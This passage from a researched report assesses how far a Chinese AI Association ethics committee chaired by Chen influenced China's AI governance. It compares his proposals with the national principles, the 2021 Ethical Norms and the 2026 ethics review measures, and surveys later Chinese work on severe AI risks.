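Peter Hershock, of the East-West Center in Hawaii, distinguished tools, which are objects people can decline to use, from technologies, which are whole systems of practices that nobody can fully leave. Someone can refuse to own a gun, for example, but still has to live in a society that weapons have shaped. Hershock said that most AI ethics guidelines deal with faulty design and deliberate misuse, which are risks of tools, but neglect the risks of the system as a whole.

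Of the systemic risks, Hershock worried most about how companies obtain data. Online services attract people's attention, learn from their behaviour what they want and fear, and use this to hold their attention more effectively. He feared that people would lose the ability to direct their own attention, and therefore to notice mistakes and change course. He called the point at which correction becomes impossible an "ethical singularity", and thought it could arrive long before any superintelligent machine.

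Hershock accepted that professional codes and laws might be enough to deal with faulty design and misuse, so his argument implies that guidelines have limits, not that they are useless. Laws can also cover more than he implied. A ban on profiling children, like the one Xu Ke described, restricts collecting data as well as using it later. Hershock's remedy was a "global ethical ecosystem" of deliberation across cultures and generations, which is much vaguer than the rules he criticised.

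The panel's two Chinese speakers were closer to the committee's original plan. Zhu Jing, a philosopher at Xiamen University, argued that AI governance needs a better understanding of human nature, including people's tendency to treat machines as human. He asked whether AI could help people overcome their prejudice against those who are different. Duan Weiwen, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned that data leave "scars" because people cannot remove unfavourable traces systems have recorded about them. He also discussed self-driving cars, another of the committee's five sectors. These cars must constantly record the road and their own interiors, and Duan thought existing law and ethics were far from ready for this. He called for a new social contract to balance technological progress against risk.

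### A textbook without a clear link to the committee

The AI ethics website of Chen's university, the University of Science and Technology of China, recommends one textbook, 人工智能伦理导引 (Introduction to AI Ethics). It gives only the book's title and does not mention the committee. The listing shows that the university endorsed the book for teaching, but it is not enough evidence to count the book as a committee publication.

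The rest of the reading list for students in Hefei includes three technical papers that Yao co-wrote, one of which applies multi-objective learning to fairness, and a chapter by van den Hoven and a colleague on "value-sensitive design", which means building ethical values into a product from the start. Yao and van den Hoven had both taken part in the committee's forums, so some of the same ideas reached its audience and Chen's students. The list also recommends *The Great Demographic Reversal*, a book about the economics of ageing populations, which fits Chen's interest in elder care. The list does not include any CAAI documents.

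### After June 2021

The Hangzhou forum is the latest recorded activity that names the committee. No later forum, course, technical standard or public statement can be traced to the committee, though it may have continued working. Chinese societies often announce their events on the messaging app WeChat, where outside search engines find little, and the committee's name change makes its work harder to follow. No evidence links CAAI's joint appeal on global AI governance or Chen's July 2026 talk in Beijing to the committee.

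## How much did the committee count in China's governance of AI?

The committee probably had very little effect on China's AI rules. Other bodies wrote all the main texts, no source traces any part of them to the committee, and Chen was not in the group that wrote the national principles. He may have had some influence in private, but there is no evidence of it.

### The race to publish principles

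The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national AI plan in July 2017. Hou counts about 15 uses of the word "ethics" in it and notes that it treats laws and ethical norms as safeguards for the country's AI strategy. The plan gave many organisations a reason to write about AI ethics. CAAI appointed Chen in 2018, though no source says it did so in response to the plan.

Xinhua announced Chen's committee in January 2019, before the Ministry of Science and Technology had created its own expert committee on AI governance. By the end of June, the ministry's committee and two other organisations had all published something.

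| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | Issues the national AI plan |
| January 2019 | CAAI | Chen announces plans for guidelines |
| March 2019 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Sets up the national expert committee |
| 26 May 2019 | CAAI | Launches Chen's committee, according to Hou |
| 28 May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Publishes the Beijing AI Principles |
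| 31 May 2019 | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Publishes a draft pledge for companies |
| 17 June 2019 | National expert committee | Publishes eight governance principles |
| 25 September 2021 | National expert committee | Publishes the Ethical Norms |

The Beijing principles cover the research, development, use, governance and long-term planning of AI. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the eight national principles in full: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The national committee took about three months to produce them.

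The Ethical Norms turned these principles into more detailed guidance. The Chinese text of the norms has six basic requirements: promote human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Eighteen specific requirements follow: five for managing AI, four for research and development, four for supplying products, and five for using them. For example, suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI and give them a simple way to opt out.

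### Chen's proposals beside the national texts

Chen's proposals overlap with the national principles and norms in their general aims, but differ on research and business.

| Point | Chen | National principles and norms |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Human well-being; do good as well as prevent harm | Human well-being, with respect for human rights |
| Social problems | Ageing, uneven resources, unbalanced development | Regional gaps, disadvantaged groups, the digital divide |
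| Keeping rules current | A loop in which new social needs set new tasks for research | "Agile governance", which adjusts rules as risks emerge |
| Research | Usually value-neutral, so regulators should treat it differently from applications | Researchers have ethical duties, including checks for bias |
| Business | Combine market and non-market factors to meet needs that commerce neglects | Obey market rules; avoid data and platform monopolies |
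| Loss of control | Unlikely soon; needs scientific research | People can stop an AI system at any time |
| Responsibility | No specific rule | Humans are ultimately responsible |

The shared aim of human well-being is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because almost everyone writing on the subject had that aim. Hou finds similar aims in three other Chinese texts from 2019: a report by a national standards institute, Tencent's report on technology ethics, and the young scientists' declaration in Shanghai.

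The timing also makes it unlikely that the national principles of June 2019 borrowed directly from Chen's three-level scheme. Xinhua published his outline of the scheme on 12 June, five days before the principles appeared, and the science minister had said in May that the national committee was already drafting them.

The three-level scheme resembles what the state later did. The 2021 norms were presented as a refinement of the 2019 principles, and binding rules followed. But moving from general principles to detailed rules is a common way to make policy, and the government could easily have done so without hearing of Chen's scheme.

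Chen and the national norms disagree most clearly about research. In June 2021, Chen argued that AI research is usually value-neutral. Under the national norms issued three months later, developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and develop algorithms, and avoid bias in both. The 2019 principles had already called for removing bias from algorithm design.

Chen proposed innovation for public justice as the successor to purely commercial innovation, an idea with no real counterpart in the national texts. They call on companies to compete fairly and serve the public interest, but do not treat commerce itself as the main source of ethical problems. The later rules on ethics review use the phrase "responsible innovation", which sounds closer to Chen's idea, but Hou shows that the philosopher Duan Weiwen was already using this term in 2017, before the committee existed.

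Direct evidence of influence is also missing. New America says the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the national committee's first meeting, but doesn't mention Chen. Chen could have been among those the national committee consulted on the 2021 norms, since the published text doesn't name them.

A survey of Chinese AI ethics by Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020) covers the national principles, the Beijing principles and the work of Tencent and Baidu, but leaves out Chen's committee. The omission is notable because Huang was a member of the national committee. But the survey was about published principles and technical work, and Chen's committee had no guidelines to discuss.

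It is more plausible that national policy influenced Chen than that he influenced it, but neither is documented. The 2017 plan came before his appointment, and his December 2019 article came after the national principles. Hou's summary of the article does not show Chen drawing on those principles.

### Who sat on the state bodies

New America lists seven members of the national expert committee in June 2019, and Chen was not one of them. The chairman was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The others were Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii.

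Chen's profile at the University of Science and Technology of China lists no post on a state AI governance body either, but it does list him as director of a centre for robot technology standards. Such standards belong to the bottom level of his scheme, so this post may have brought him closer to practical rule-making than the ethics committee did. Without a membership list for Chen's committee, it is impossible to check whether any other members advised the state.

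Zeng Yi links CAAI to the state bodies. According to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from a brain-inspired AI project, he joined the national expert committee in 2019 and the AI committee of China's national science ethics body in 2020. He has also chaired CAAI's Committee on Mind Computation since 2022. But that committee is separate from Chen's, and Zeng became its chair after the national expert committee had published both its principles and its norms.

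Xue provides a looser link. Tsinghua University's profile lists him as a member of the standing committee that helps lead the China Association for Science and Technology, to which CAAI belongs. These connections would have made it easy for CAAI to pass ideas to the state, but they do not show that it passed on any of Chen's.

### From voluntary principles to duties

Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2021 norms include penalties. The norms cover companies, universities and individuals, and contain strong language, including a ban on using AI for illegal activities. But the expert committee that issued them could only explain them and guide their use. A company that ignored the advice on ethics review would face penalties only if it also broke some other rule.

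Binding duties came from China's general system for regulating science ethics. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces them to a 2022 policy document and 2023 trial measures on ethics review. The trial measures made institutions responsible for reviewing their own work and added outside expert review for high-risk projects. They covered science in general, and the government then wrote a more detailed version for AI.

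CSET's translation of the August 2025 draft lists 11 bodies behind it, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One was the China Association for Science and Technology, CAAI's umbrella organisation. This is the closest known link between CAAI and the drafting of the rules, but nothing indicates that the umbrella organisation consulted Chen's committee.

The final trial version is dated 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that ten government departments released it on 3 April.

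### How ethics review works under the 2026 measures

The measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do such work are responsible for reviewing it.

Under the final Chinese text, whether these organisations must set up an ethics committee depends on the conditions in the 2023 measures. Geopolitechs interprets the new measures as requiring one at every such organisation that develops AI, which is probably too broad. An organisation without a committee can hire an outside "service centre" to do the review. Local authorities or government departments may set up these centres and must supervise them.

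Take the example of the care robot again. Before starting work on it, the project leader would have to submit a plan that describes the algorithms, the sources of data, the intended users, the ethical risks and what the company would do in an emergency. At least five committee members would normally meet to consider it, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They would examine six matters:

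1. **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
2. **Fairness:** whether the training data and the design of the system could lead to discrimination.
3. **Control:** whether the robot works reliably in unusual conditions and its users can intervene.
4. **Transparency:** whether the company explains the robot's purpose, workings and risks.
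5. **Responsibility:** whether records make it possible to trace what went wrong, and whether the staff are qualified.
6. **Privacy:** whether the company protects personal data, such as video from the owner's home.

The committee would have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, with extra time for complicated cases. It would recheck an approved project, usually at least once a year, and could suspend or stop it. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. An emergency review should generally take no more than 72 hours.

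Some projects also need a second review by government-appointed experts. Geopolitechs says these high-risk projects include AI that can mobilise public opinion, makes highly autonomous decisions or merges closely with humans. A care robot that acted with little human supervision might therefore need a second review. However, a project can skip it if the state already checks ethics when it registers or approves that kind of AI.

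The final version lists privacy as a separate matter for review, while the draft had five headings and none for privacy. The final version also bars a service centre from conducting both the first review and the re-examination of the same project.

Violations of the measures can lead to penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. This makes them much stronger than anything a learned society could issue. But most reviews still depend on a committee inside the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. The measures require the organisation to protect the committee's independence, though this may not remove the conflict of interest that Liu Xiao described at the 2021 forum.

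The government is still working out how to apply the measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would start in provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI. It mentioned algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as growing risks. Emotional dependence is close to Chen's 2020 question about robots that display feelings.

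The measures give scientific associations several optional tasks, though they name neither CAAI nor Chen's committee. Associations may help write and test ethics standards, study methods of review, train specialists and educate the public. Article 34 also allows them to write detailed norms and guides on ethics review for their own fields. The 2021 norms had already invited learned societies to draw up more specific rules.

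Article 34 could help fill a gap in the review system. A committee can ask whether the company protects video from an older person's home, but the measures do not specify how long the robot may keep it. A CAAI guide could suggest a limit. Reviewers would have to follow the limit only if a regulator adopted it, but it could spare each committee from setting its own.

### Where work on severe risks now sits

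In 2019 Chen judged that loss of control was unlikely in the short term, and he left the long-term danger to future research. Chinese work on that danger has since grown, mostly in other organisations.

A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Both bodies belong to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, including terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and humans losing control of advanced systems. Its proposed safeguards include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building "circuit breakers" that can stop a system in extreme situations.

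The framework isn't binding, but it can lead to rules quickly. Four months after the first version appeared in 2024, the standards committee published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Chen wanted a similar process for his own guidelines.

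Many research groups, universities and companies contributed to the framework. Sheehan and Singer name only some of them, including Alibaba and Huawei but not CAAI, so CAAI could still have had a minor part.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has a different purpose. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (Meinhardt and Webster), it describes its role as representing China in talks with those institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, or that it tested AI models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the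 industry ministry.

Singer and colleagues credit Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, among others, with building the association. Both had been on the national expert committee in 2019, so they went from working on national principles to working internationally on severe risks. The study does not mention CAAI or Chen, and there is no other evidence that Chen's committee had a part in the association.

### A forum for the state, or a body it passed by?

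Chen hoped that his committee would prepare ideas for the state to adopt, and there are some reasons to think a learned society could do this. CSET notes that Chinese social organisations must register with the government and that the Communist Party or a state body oversees them. CAAI could therefore pass on advice without leaving a public record. The committee's forums also discussed privacy, fairness and human control, which all appear in the 2026 measures.

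But the shared topics are weak evidence, because privacy, fairness and controllability were already in the national principles of June 2019. At the 2021 forum, Xu Ke based his account of legal protections on a bill that the state had already drafted, so in that case the ideas went from the state to the forum.

Published guidelines can reach officials without such a private channel. Hou notes that the Chinese standards institute, for its 2019 report, consulted the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, roughly CAAI's counterpart. Because the Japanese society had finished a text that others could use, it has a documented link to Chinese work on AI ethics that Chen's committee lacks.

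The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, shows what a Chinese association can achieve with a ministry's support. The alliance published its draft pledge five days after Chen's committee launched. According to Singer and colleagues, it later released safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies had signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

CAAI also faces competition from other learned societies. According to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025), the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which was still "in preparation", held a national forum that November on science ethics in the age of AI. A senior official of CAAI's umbrella organisation gave opening remarks.

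The state therefore more likely bypassed the committee than quietly adopted its ideas. However, it has invited learned societies to write detailed norms since 2021, and the elder-care guidelines that Chen's committee planned in 2019 would still be useful to the people who now have to review care robots.
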